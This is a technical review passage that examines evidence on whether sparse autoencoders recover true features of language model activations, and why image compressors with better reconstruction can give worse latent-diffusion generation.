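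| Rule | Scores 3, 2.5, 0.4 become | Scores 1, 0.2, 0.1 become | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| BatchTopK with k = 1 | 3, 2.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.8 | 3, 2.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 |

L0 is the average number of active units. Users set it directly for TopK and BatchTopK, and through a penalty in the loss for JumpReLU.

Sparsity weakens the general argument that a decoder can undo any change to the code, because most ways of mixing the units would activate more of them. So it seems reasonable to hope that an SAE with few active units and a low error has found the true features. Researchers commonly plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error at the same L0.

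### Too few active units

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this hope on artificial activations with known features. They used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and made some features more likely to be active together and others less likely. On average, 11 features were active, so the true L0 was 11.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some units mixed several features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every unit mixed features.

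Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features, with the same average of five active units. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The correct dictionary (the set of decoder directions) has to leave out about six active features per input, while a dictionary that mixes features can partly represent the ones it leaves out.

Mixing may not explain the whole gap, because the trained SAE has a bias that can add the average contribution of the missing features to every reconstruction, while the hand-built SAE has no biases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide more direct evidence in a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from the correct features and towards mixtures.

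### Why mixing lowers the error

The same study shows the cause with a calculation that uses two perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when active. In 40% of inputs only the first is active, in another 40% both are, and in the rest neither is. The SAE has two units but can use only one per input. The first unit's direction is (1, 0) in the correct dictionary, but in the mixed one it tilts towards the second feature, to (0.83, 0.55).

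| Input | Share of inputs | Correct reconstruction | Error | Mixed reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 40% | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.69, 0.46) | 0.31 |
| (1, 1) | 40% | (1, 0) | 1 | (1.15, 0.77) | 0.08 |
| (0, 0) | 20% | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.40 | | 0.15 |

The mixed unit does worse when only the first feature is active, but gains much more when both are active. A dictionary with one unit for the first feature and one for the sum of the two would have no error.

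In this example the second feature never occurs alone, so one could argue that the sum is a feature in its own right. Mixing also lowers the error when each feature sometimes occurs alone. If a quarter of inputs contain only the first feature, a quarter only the second and a quarter both, the correct dictionary has an error of 0.25. Tilting one unit about 32 degrees toward the other feature reduces the error to 0.10.

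Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss. The proof tilts the unit for feature i toward feature j by adding a small amount ε of feature j to it. When that unit is active and the SAE has left out an active feature j, the error falls by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. Any increase in error is proportional to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. In the two-feature example, a tilt of ε = 0.01 lowers it by about 0.008.

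This failure is more serious than the one in the one-unit model with a planted direction, where loss was misleading only in comparisons between different activations. Here the architecture and L0 stay the same, and gradient descent itself moves from the correct code to a worse one.

The theorem assumes that the encoder and decoder share weights and have no biases, and it requires only that features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. In the five-feature experiments, which used BatchTopK SAEs with biases, mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero. When the correlation was negative, the units contained a negative amount of the other feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the theorem accounts for this, but the product of two positive strengths is always positive, so the proof predicts positive mixing.

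The biases probably explain the difference. If a bias already adds the average amount of a missing feature, a unit needs to correct only for how much more or less common that feature is when the unit is active. The theorem shows that a low L0 causes mixing, but it does not predict the sign or amount of mixing in SAEs trained in practice.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry unit containing a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Amplifying that unit to steer the model would also push the activations in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

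### Choosing L0

At values of L0 below 11, the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained SAE. A researcher comparing the two on a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. This problem disappears at the true L0, where the SAE can represent all the active features. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, and researchers cannot infer it from the error, because allowing more active units generally lowers the error whether or not the features are right.

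Starting training with too low an L0 can also leave an SAE with wrong features, even if the L0 is raised later. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many units were still wrong at the end.

They propose a check that needs no labels or known features: the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. If several units contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike and the average rises. In the 50-feature model the average was lowest at the true L0, and this remained roughly true when the features overlapped.

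They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 units on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In layer 5, the average similarity was high at low L0, fell until L0 reached about 200, and then stayed nearly flat over a wide range. An L0 of about 200 also gave the best results on more than 100 tests of how well a few units can predict a concept. In layer 12, the similarity was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this measure.

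Because the curve can be so flat, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out L0 values that are far too low. The check also requires training a separate SAE for each candidate L0. In addition, the features of a language model may not be nearly perpendicular. If related concepts have similar directions, the correct dictionary will contain similar directions too, and the best SAE may not have the lowest average similarity.

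There may also be no single correct L0. In layer 12, some units seemed to represent cleaner concepts at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some units and too low for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each unit, worked better at a high L0.

### Thousands of features in a small space

Setting L0 correctly is not always enough for an SAE to recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs 3,200 units and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

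In one test where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both had an explained variance of 0.67, but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

In the other test, feature frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language models. The most common features were active in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about three per million. Three of the four architectures had an explained variance of 0.71 but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

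The distribution of feature frequencies helps explain the second result. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the times a feature is active, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. Since the features have similar strengths, an SAE can ignore the rarer half and lose almost no explained variance. PCA similarly neglects directions with low variance, but here ignoring a feature has little effect because the feature is rare.

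Frequency can't explain the failure in the first test, where all features were equally common. TopK's success there shows that an SAE can learn the correct directions from these data. The other architectures may have failed because of how they select active units during training, rather than because reconstruction favors the wrong features.

To separate these explanations, we need to know whether TopK also reconstructed the data better. Korznikov and colleagues show TopK's explained variance at equal frequencies only in a plot, but they give exact figures for both measures on a second artificial dataset, SynthSAEBench.

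### Loss and recovery on SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 units because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer units than there are features.

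Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on these data. The recovery score is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest decoder direction.

| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
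| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |

They present these figures as confirmation that explained variance can be high while recovery is poor, which is true of most rows. But the two measures rank the eight models almost identically. Only BatchTopK and JumpReLU at an L0 of 100 change places, and they are nearly tied. Explained variance is a poor measure here of how many features an SAE has found, but choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would still have picked the one with the best features.

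The ranking no longer holds when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add another architecture, the matching-pursuit SAE, to their experiments. This SAE chooses its active units one at a time, picking the direction that best fits the input, subtracting that direction's contribution, and repeating this on the remainder. Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, it can find better combinations than an encoder that scores all units at once.

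Matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five architectures tested, but their directions matched the true features poorly, and their units were poor at detecting when a feature was active. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but generally had the best features. Their loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first n units, with a different n for each. This encourages the early units to represent common, general concepts.

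To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for every architecture except matching pursuit, where it rose while recovery of the features got worse. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the input without learning the features themselves.

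The two groups disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which came last on both measures in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. The recovery score in those tests appears to average over all the true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which can stay high when a code misses many features. The training settings also differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score.

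Even the best SAEs on this benchmark, which were Matryoshka SAEs, detected features less well than a supervised classifier. Their F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, was about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features much more accurately than the SAEs did.

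*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAE units whose decoder direction matches a feature but which do not activate when the feature occurs. A recovery score based only on directions would count these units as successes, so it is useful to measure detection separately.

### Baselines with random parts

We have no list of a real language model's true features to compare with an SAE's, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* looks for indirect evidence by testing whether SAEs improve performance on practical classification tasks. Korznikov and colleagues instead test whether SAEs do better than versions in which some parts stay random.

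In the first of three such versions, the decoder directions are random and fixed, while the encoder trains normally. In the second, the decoder trains, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's directions are random and fixed, and only its thresholds and the decoder train. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

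| Version | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one unit | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the prediction test, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The editing test changes the code for a word such as "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each unit and another use the description to predict when the unit would be active. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one with a nearly random decoder.

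Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept by chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs fitted to language models with random weights had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those fitted to trained models.

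The baselines are less random than they sound, however. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with any given direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these decoder directions have almost no chance of closely matching a given feature, but they can still move a long way towards one. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The version with a fully random decoder also has a trained encoder, which determines when each unit is active, so the prediction test still measures something the model learned.

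No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three measures. The random decoder comes closest at predicting concepts but is much worse at editing, and the nearly random decoder has the opposite strengths. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Meta's Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for prediction and 20 of 30 for editing, and it had higher explained variance in all 30. Explained variance, which measures reconstruction, therefore separated trained SAEs from partly random ones most reliably, but it cannot show that the trained features are correct.

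### When recovery is possible

An SAE can find the wrong code even when its reconstruction is perfect. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features point in opposite directions and largely cancel. An SAE with exactly the right directions then outputs the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the vector without error, but it understates the second feature and misses the third.

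This doesn't happen when only one feature is active, because there is no other feature to cancel it. Cui and colleagues prove that, as the chance of two features being active together approaches zero, the best SAE recovers the features exactly, provided that opposing features never overlap positively. They also prove that, with as many units as features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the units. When features are less sparse, full recovery is not guaranteed. They suggest giving less weight in the loss to the input dimensions that mix the most features.

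An older theorem, proved by Donoho and Elad in 2003, allows several active features if their directions are different enough. It guarantees that a sparse code is unique when the number of active features is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. On SynthSAEBench, a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbor averages about 0.15, so the guarantee covers at most three active features, far fewer than the average of 34. A code with more active features can still be unique, because the bound has to hold for the worst combination of features.

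Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a weaker condition that covers only the combinations of features that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs trained separately on the same data will learn nearly the same directions and codes if both have a low error on almost every input, if directions active in any two inputs are nearly perpendicular as a group, and if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. As the error shrinks to zero, so does the possible difference between the SAEs.

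Without such conditions, the same dictionary can represent an input with different codes that have the same error. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the unit vector halfway between them. With two active units, it can reconstruct the input (2, 1) exactly, either as twice the first direction plus the second or as the first direction plus 1.41 times the halfway one.

Nelson and colleagues tested several changes to the standard TopK SAE on artificial data and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. These included allowing negative codes, adding a penalty that keeps directions distinct, and giving the encoder several steps to choose its active units. Stability here is the average similarity between matching decoder directions in separately trained SAEs.

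| SAE | Error, artificial data | Stability | Error, Pythia-160M | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| TopK with negative codes | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 |
| All three changes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 |

On the artificial data, SAEs with lower error were also more stable, but on Pythia-160M the SAE with the lowest error was the least stable. If two SAEs find different features, at least one must have missed the true ones. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder.

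Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder and matching pursuit both choose units more carefully than an ordinary encoder, but only the multistep encoder led to good features on artificial data. One likely reason is that Nelson and colleagues gave the SAE the correct L0 and as many units as there were features. The SAEs on SynthSAEBench had only one unit for every four features, so even the best possible encoder could not have reconstructed everything from the true features. A better encoder may therefore improve the features when the dictionary has enough units, and otherwise help the SAE fit mixtures of features.

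### Replies and the limits of artificial data

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Their TopK results support this distinction, since TopK recovered most features in the simplest test. But that advantage did not hold on Gemma-2-2B, where partly random versions of TopK also performed nearly as well as the trained one.

Groups of SAE units may represent a concept together even if no single unit does. Korznikov and colleagues tested this defense of SAEs by predicting each concept from five units instead of one. The best partly random version was still only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE. They also point out that users usually label and edit units one at a time, so units that represent concepts only in groups would not suit those uses.

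The tests with 3,200 features may also be harder than the problem in a language model. They have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs trained on Gemma had 160 active units in 2,304 dimensions, about a third as many per dimension. With so many features in only 100 dimensions, even the correct directions give ambiguous scores. An active feature scores about 1 along its own direction, but chance overlaps would also give about 50 of the 3,180 inactive features a score above 1.

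The features in Korznikov and colleagues' data are independent, so they argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. This doesn't necessarily follow, since Bardone and Goldt found that correlated factors made a hidden direction much easier to learn, though their network was a classifier. Results on SynthSAEBench fit the argument better, because stronger correlations slightly reduced how well SAEs detected features, even as they raised explained variance.

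All these tests assume that features are directions. Some concepts may have a different form, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an SAE can reconstruct activations that violate its assumptions, and that adding units provides more candidate directions but isn't evidence that the model uses them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see artificial data as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they don't. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap.

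Reconstruction remains a useful check despite these failures. Nelson and colleagues' guarantee requires a low error, and a code that omits much of an activation vector may omit something the language model uses. They tested this by feeding the reconstructions back into Pythia-160M. The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error also harmed the model's text predictions least, with a prediction loss of 3.91 compared with 3.97 for TopK. The accuracy of predicting concepts from the code was about 0.91 for all the SAEs.

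A high error is harder to interpret when L0 or the number of units is too low. The SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features had an error of 4.88 because it was limited to five active units, even though its features were correct. Before rejecting an SAE for poor reconstruction, a user can raise L0 and check whether the error falls without the directions becoming more alike.

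## Image compressors for generators: better reconstruction, worse generation

Image generation needs a code whose distribution is easy to learn, whereas in the earlier cases a code was useful if a classifier or a person could read something from it. Many image-generation systems use latent diffusion, in which an autoencoder first learns to compress images into codes. A second network, the generator, then learns to produce new codes, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into images. Researchers usually call the autoencoder a tokenizer, but "compressor" is clearer here.

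SD-VAE, a widely used compressor, turns a color image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers, or channels, at each. The generator then works with 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. In a common form of training, it receives a mixture of a code x and random noise ε,

xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

with t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict ε − x. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to move step by step towards a clean code.

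The reconstruction loss does not measure how hard the codes are for a generator to learn. Suppose every image has a code of two equal numbers between 0 and 1, so that all codes lie on a straight line. If we cut the range of the second number into 1,000 pieces and shuffle them, a flexible decoder can undo the shuffle, so every reconstruction stays the same. But the codes now lie on 1,000 short segments scattered over a square. The generator has to learn where each segment is, and a small mistake near the end of a segment can produce a completely different image.

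### Scoring reconstructions and generated images

The usual score for both stages is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained classifier called Inception computes features for two sets of images, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID is better. Reconstruction FID (rFID) compares reconstructions with the originals, and generation FID (gFID) compares generated images with real ones.

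FID compares whole sets of images, so a decoder that returned a perfect copy of the wrong image every time could still have an rFID of zero. Researchers therefore also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the squared error of each image. A 10-decibel increase in PSNR means the squared error is one tenth as large.

rFID and PSNR can disagree. In *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation*, Hansen-Estruch, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a compressor called ViTok, then froze its encoder and retrained the decoder with an added adversarial loss. This loss rewards reconstructions that a second network cannot tell from real images. rFID improved from about 1.6 to 0.5, but PSNR fell from 26.1 to 24.4, which means the squared error rose by roughly 50%. gFID improved from 5.5 to 4.9. The codes had not changed, so the generated images improved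 because the decoder had become better at filling in plausible texture.

### More channels

Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, varied the number of channels in the code. Their compressors turn an image into a 16 by 16 grid with 16, 32 or 64 channels at each position. For each compressor, they trained a small and a large generator on ImageNet for 80 epochs. They also trained versions of the compressors whose codes had to resemble the features of DINOv2, the predecessor of the joint-embedding model DINOv3.

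| Channels | Aligned with DINOv2 | rFID | PSNR | gFID, small generator | gFID, large generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | no | 0.43 | 24.8 | 21.2 | 8.8 |
| 32 | no | 0.24 | 26.8 | 31.9 | 11.2 |
| 64 | no | 0.18 | 28.6 | 45.8 | 16.5 |
| 16 | yes | 0.56 | 24.3 | 19.3 | 8.5 |
| 32 | yes | 0.33 | 25.8 | 19.9 | 8.4 |
| 64 | yes | 0.23 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 13.2 |

Without alignment, going from 16 to 64 channels cut the squared error by more than half but roughly doubled gFID. Of the three compressors, the one that scored best on both reconstruction measures was the worst for generation.

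The alignment loss has two parts. A linear map gives the DINOv2 features as many channels as the code. The first part of the loss compares these features with the code at each position and penalizes a cosine similarity below 0.5. The second part compares pairs of positions, so that two places in an image have similar codes if DINOv2 gives them similar features. In a shorter test with 32 channels, each part alone lowered gFID from 29.4 to between 28 and 29, while both together lowered it to 24.8.

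At every code size, alignment made reconstruction slightly worse and generation better. The aligned 32-channel compressor beat the unaligned 16-channel one on both. But the tradeoff remained, since the aligned 64-channel codes still produced much worse generated images than the aligned 32-channel codes.

These results also depend on how much compute is used for training. When Yao and colleagues enlarged the generator from 0.1 to 1.6 billion parameters, the gap between unaligned 16- and 32-channel codes narrowed but did not close. Generators may therefore be able to use a larger code but need more compute to learn it.

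### Larger codes and larger compressors

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues varied both the number of positions and the number of channels in the code. The total count of numbers in the code predicted reconstruction quality well, regardless of how they were split between positions and channels. Generation was best at an intermediate size of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the grid. Smaller codes gave the decoder too little information to draw a good image, and the generator learned poorly with larger ones, especially those with more than 32 channels.

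Enlarging the networks while keeping the code the same size helped less. A bigger encoder improved neither reconstruction nor generation, and a bigger decoder improved reconstruction but had little effect on generation. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues concluded that extra computation is better used on the generator.

In *GigaTok*, Xiong, Liew and colleagues (2025) found a sharper conflict with a different kind of code. Their compressor encodes an image as 256 tokens, each chosen from a list of 16,384, and the generator predicts the tokens one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Each token holds at most 14 bits, so a code holds at most 256 × 14 = 3,584 bits, however large the compressor is. Larger compressors still improved rFID and worsened gFID, so the conflict does not require a longer code.

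To find out why, they trained the same small generator on codes from each compressor. Its prediction loss on held-out images rose with compressor size, which they took as a sign that the codes had become too complex. Part of the rise may be unavoidable, since a code that contains more information about the image is harder to predict. But that alone would not explain why the generated images got worse.

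Alignment helped, as it had for Yao, Yang and Wang. Xiong and colleagues added a loss that makes features inside the decoder resemble those of DINOv2. With this loss, enlarging the compressor from 136 million to 2.9 billion parameters improved rFID from 1.01 to 0.79 and gFID from 4.05 to 3.15. The largest compressor also trained for three times as many epochs, so size may not account for the whole improvement.

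Longer training brought back the conflict between reconstruction and generation. In five copies of the smallest compressor, trained for between 40 and 120 epochs, reconstruction kept improving with training time, while generation improved at first and then got worse, with or without alignment. The architecture and objective were the same in all five runs, so this is stronger evidence against choosing a compressor by its reconstruction than a comparison between different designs would be.

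Linear probe accuracy did not reliably predict generation quality. During training of the largest compressor, the probe accuracy of its encoder began to fall while the generated images continued to improve. Probes of the generator's own features could also favor the worse compressor. A compressor with a larger encoder than decoder led to higher probe accuracy than one with the sizes reversed (64.5% versus 59.8%), but also to worse generation (a gFID of 6.56 versus 5.65, where lower is better).

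rFID is also easy to improve without helping the generator. When Xiong and colleagues used a stronger network for the adversarial loss, rFID fell from 0.81 to 0.51, but gFID stayed about the same, at 3.33 compared with 3.26.

A similar problem appears when developers train the compressor with more computing power. In *Towards Scalable Pre-training of Visual Tokenizers for Generation*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) call this the "pre-training scaling problem" and argue that the code must represent high-level meaning concisely. In their experiments, an ordinary autoencoder stopped improving generation after about a tenth of the largest computing budget. Their compressor, VTP, kept improving it, and the extra computing lowered gFID by 65.8% with no change to the generator's training.

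The conflict also occurs in text-to-image generation, but the scores used there may not fully reflect image quality. *Visual Generation Tuning* (2025) reports that the variant with the best reconstruction did worse on two tests of how well images match their prompts, but produced sharper lighting and finer textures than a variant with higher scores.

### Starting from a frozen vision encoder

If codes should resemble the features of a vision model, a developer could use those features as the code. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this by freezing a pretrained encoder and training only a decoder to rebuild images from its features. They call the result a representation autoencoder (RAE). With DINOv2 as the encoder, the code has 256 positions with 768 numbers each. The image has the same number of values, so this autoencoder does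 not compress it.

| Encoder | rFID | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2, trained on images with text | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |

All three frozen encoders gave better reconstructions than SD-VAE, even though two of them had never been trained to reconstruct pixels. The masked autoencoder gave the best reconstructions by a wide margin, but DINOv2 gave the best generated images.

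A standard generator did badly with the RAE's codes at first, with a gFID of 23.1 compared with 7.1 for SD-VAE's. Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the generator's width d, the number of values it uses internally for each position. If the code has n numbers per position and n is larger than d, all the generator's predictions for a position lie in a subspace with d dimensions, but the target ε − x contains noise in all n directions. As with the bottleneck of a linear autoencoder, the loss is at least the sum of the n − d smallest variances of the target.

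They tested this by training generators on a single image. The target then has variance 1 in every direction, so the average loss per number cannot fall below (n − d)/n.

| Generator width d | Numbers per position n | Lowest possible loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 768 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 384 | 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 768 | 768 | 0 | 0.02 |

Doubling the depth of a narrow generator did not help, so Zheng and colleagues added a shallow but wide final section to it. They also trained it with more noise, because a code with many related numbers can remain recognizable under noise that would hide a smaller code. They trained the decoder on slightly noisy codes, since generated codes are never exactly right. With these changes, the system reached a gFID of 1.51.

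In *RecTok*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same wide generator with a compressor they trained themselves. Generators train on noisy codes, but adding noise to the codes of earlier compressors sharply reduced their probe accuracy. *RecTok* therefore aligns the noisy codes, instead of the clean ones, with a vision model. Going from 16 to 128 channels then improved everything they measured: rFID fell from 0.74 to 0.65, probe accuracy rose from 24% to 55%, and gFID fell from 2.75 to 2.27. So more channels do not always harm generation, though the comparison does not separate the effect of the new alignment from that of the wider generator.

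### Choosing encoder layers

The last layer of a vision encoder contains less fine detail than earlier ones. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduce RAEv2, which adds up the features of several late layers. This improves reconstruction without retraining the encoder or lengthening the code. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes a common version that averages seven layers, every other one from the 11th to the 23rd.

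Using more layers brings back the tradeoff between reconstruction and generation. *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares averages over 7 and 23 layers of DINOv3. It reports gFID with and without guidance, a common technique that improves samples by moving each prediction further from that of a weaker model.

| Layers | Change | PSNR | gFID without guidance | gFID with guidance |
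|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 22.5 | 1.65 | 1.08 |
| 23 | None | 27.0 | 3.01 | 1.25 |
| 23 | More tolerant decoder | 27.5 | 2.21 | 1.25 |
| 23 | Generator uses the decoder's coordinates | 27.0 | 2.95 | 1.07 |
| 7 | Generator uses the decoder's coordinates | 22.5 | 1.76 | 0.98 |

Du and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the generator and the decoder is a bigger problem than the extra detail. The generator is trained to treat errors in all directions of the code as equally bad, but the decoder is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose the decoder multiplies the first code number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. If the generator's errors have variance 0.1 in each number, the average squared pixel error is 9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 1. If the variances were 0.05 and 0.2, the total error in the code would be larger, but the pixel error would fall to 0.65.

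One remedy is to make the decoder more tolerant by training it on averages of randomly chosen layers. When Du and colleagues gave the old and new decoders the same generated codes, the new one lowered gFID without guidance from 3.01 to 2.21. The new decoder also had better PSNR, but its rFID was worse (0.42 compared with 0.18), so choosing by rFID would have kept the old one.

The other remedy trains the generator to produce the output of the decoder's first linear layer, without changing the decoder. This layer stretches the directions that most affect the pixels, so they count for more in the loss. Every reconstruction stays the same, but gFID with guidance falls from 1.25 to 1.07. This is a practical case of the invariance argument, since a change of coordinates that does not affect reconstruction makes the code easier to use.

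With this remedy, the 23-layer system generates images as well as the original 7-layer system and reconstructs images far more accurately. But the remedy also improves the 7-layer system, so a gap remains. It shrinks from 0.17 to about 0.09, and without guidance the 7-layer system is still clearly better. All these experiments used ImageNet photographs at one resolution.

Singh and colleagues also compared 27 encoders for use in an RAE and found that higher probe accuracy went with better generation (|r| = 0.81). When they used the same encoders only to guide the internal features of a generator working on ordinary VAE codes, higher accuracy went with slightly worse generation. Generation quality then depended on how well the features distinguished nearby from distant parts of an image. Even in RAEs, encoders with similar probe accuracy can differ greatly in generation quality. DINOv2 and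 WebSSL both scored about 84%, but their gFIDs were 3.75 and 8.60.

### What makes a code hard to generate

One proposed cause is high-frequency content, meaning code values that change rapidly between neighboring positions. Pixel reconstruction rewards any detail that lowers the error, however little it contributes to the overall picture. *Denoising Vision Transformer Autoencoder with Spectral Self-Regularization* (2025) reports that suppressing redundant high frequencies in the code lowers the generator's loss, even when the number of channels stays the same. A lower generator loss is weak evidence by itself, because removing unpredictable values makes the code easier to predict even if the images don't improve. The paper also reports that image quality does not suffer. Du and colleagues closed about half of the guided gap without removing any detail, which suggests that detail is only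 part of the cause.

Another explanation is based on how the codes are distributed. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) argues that reconstruction favors codes that lie far apart, because the decoder can then distinguish images easily. But a generator sometimes produces codes that fall in the gaps, and the decoder turns these into unrealistic images. Overlapping codes avoid this problem but make images harder to reconstruct. *Visual Generation Tuning* describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which the compressor trained for reconstruction has compact, entangled clusters and those better for generation have more spread-out codes. Its evidence is two-dimensional plots of the codes, which can distort distances.

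Yao, Yang and Wang measured how evenly the codes were spread. For a given number of channels, more even codes gave better images. But 64-channel codes aligned with DINOv2 had a worse gFID than 32-channel codes aligned with a masked autoencoder (29.9 versus 24.6), even though they were more evenly spread. Evenness therefore cannot explain the effect of code size.

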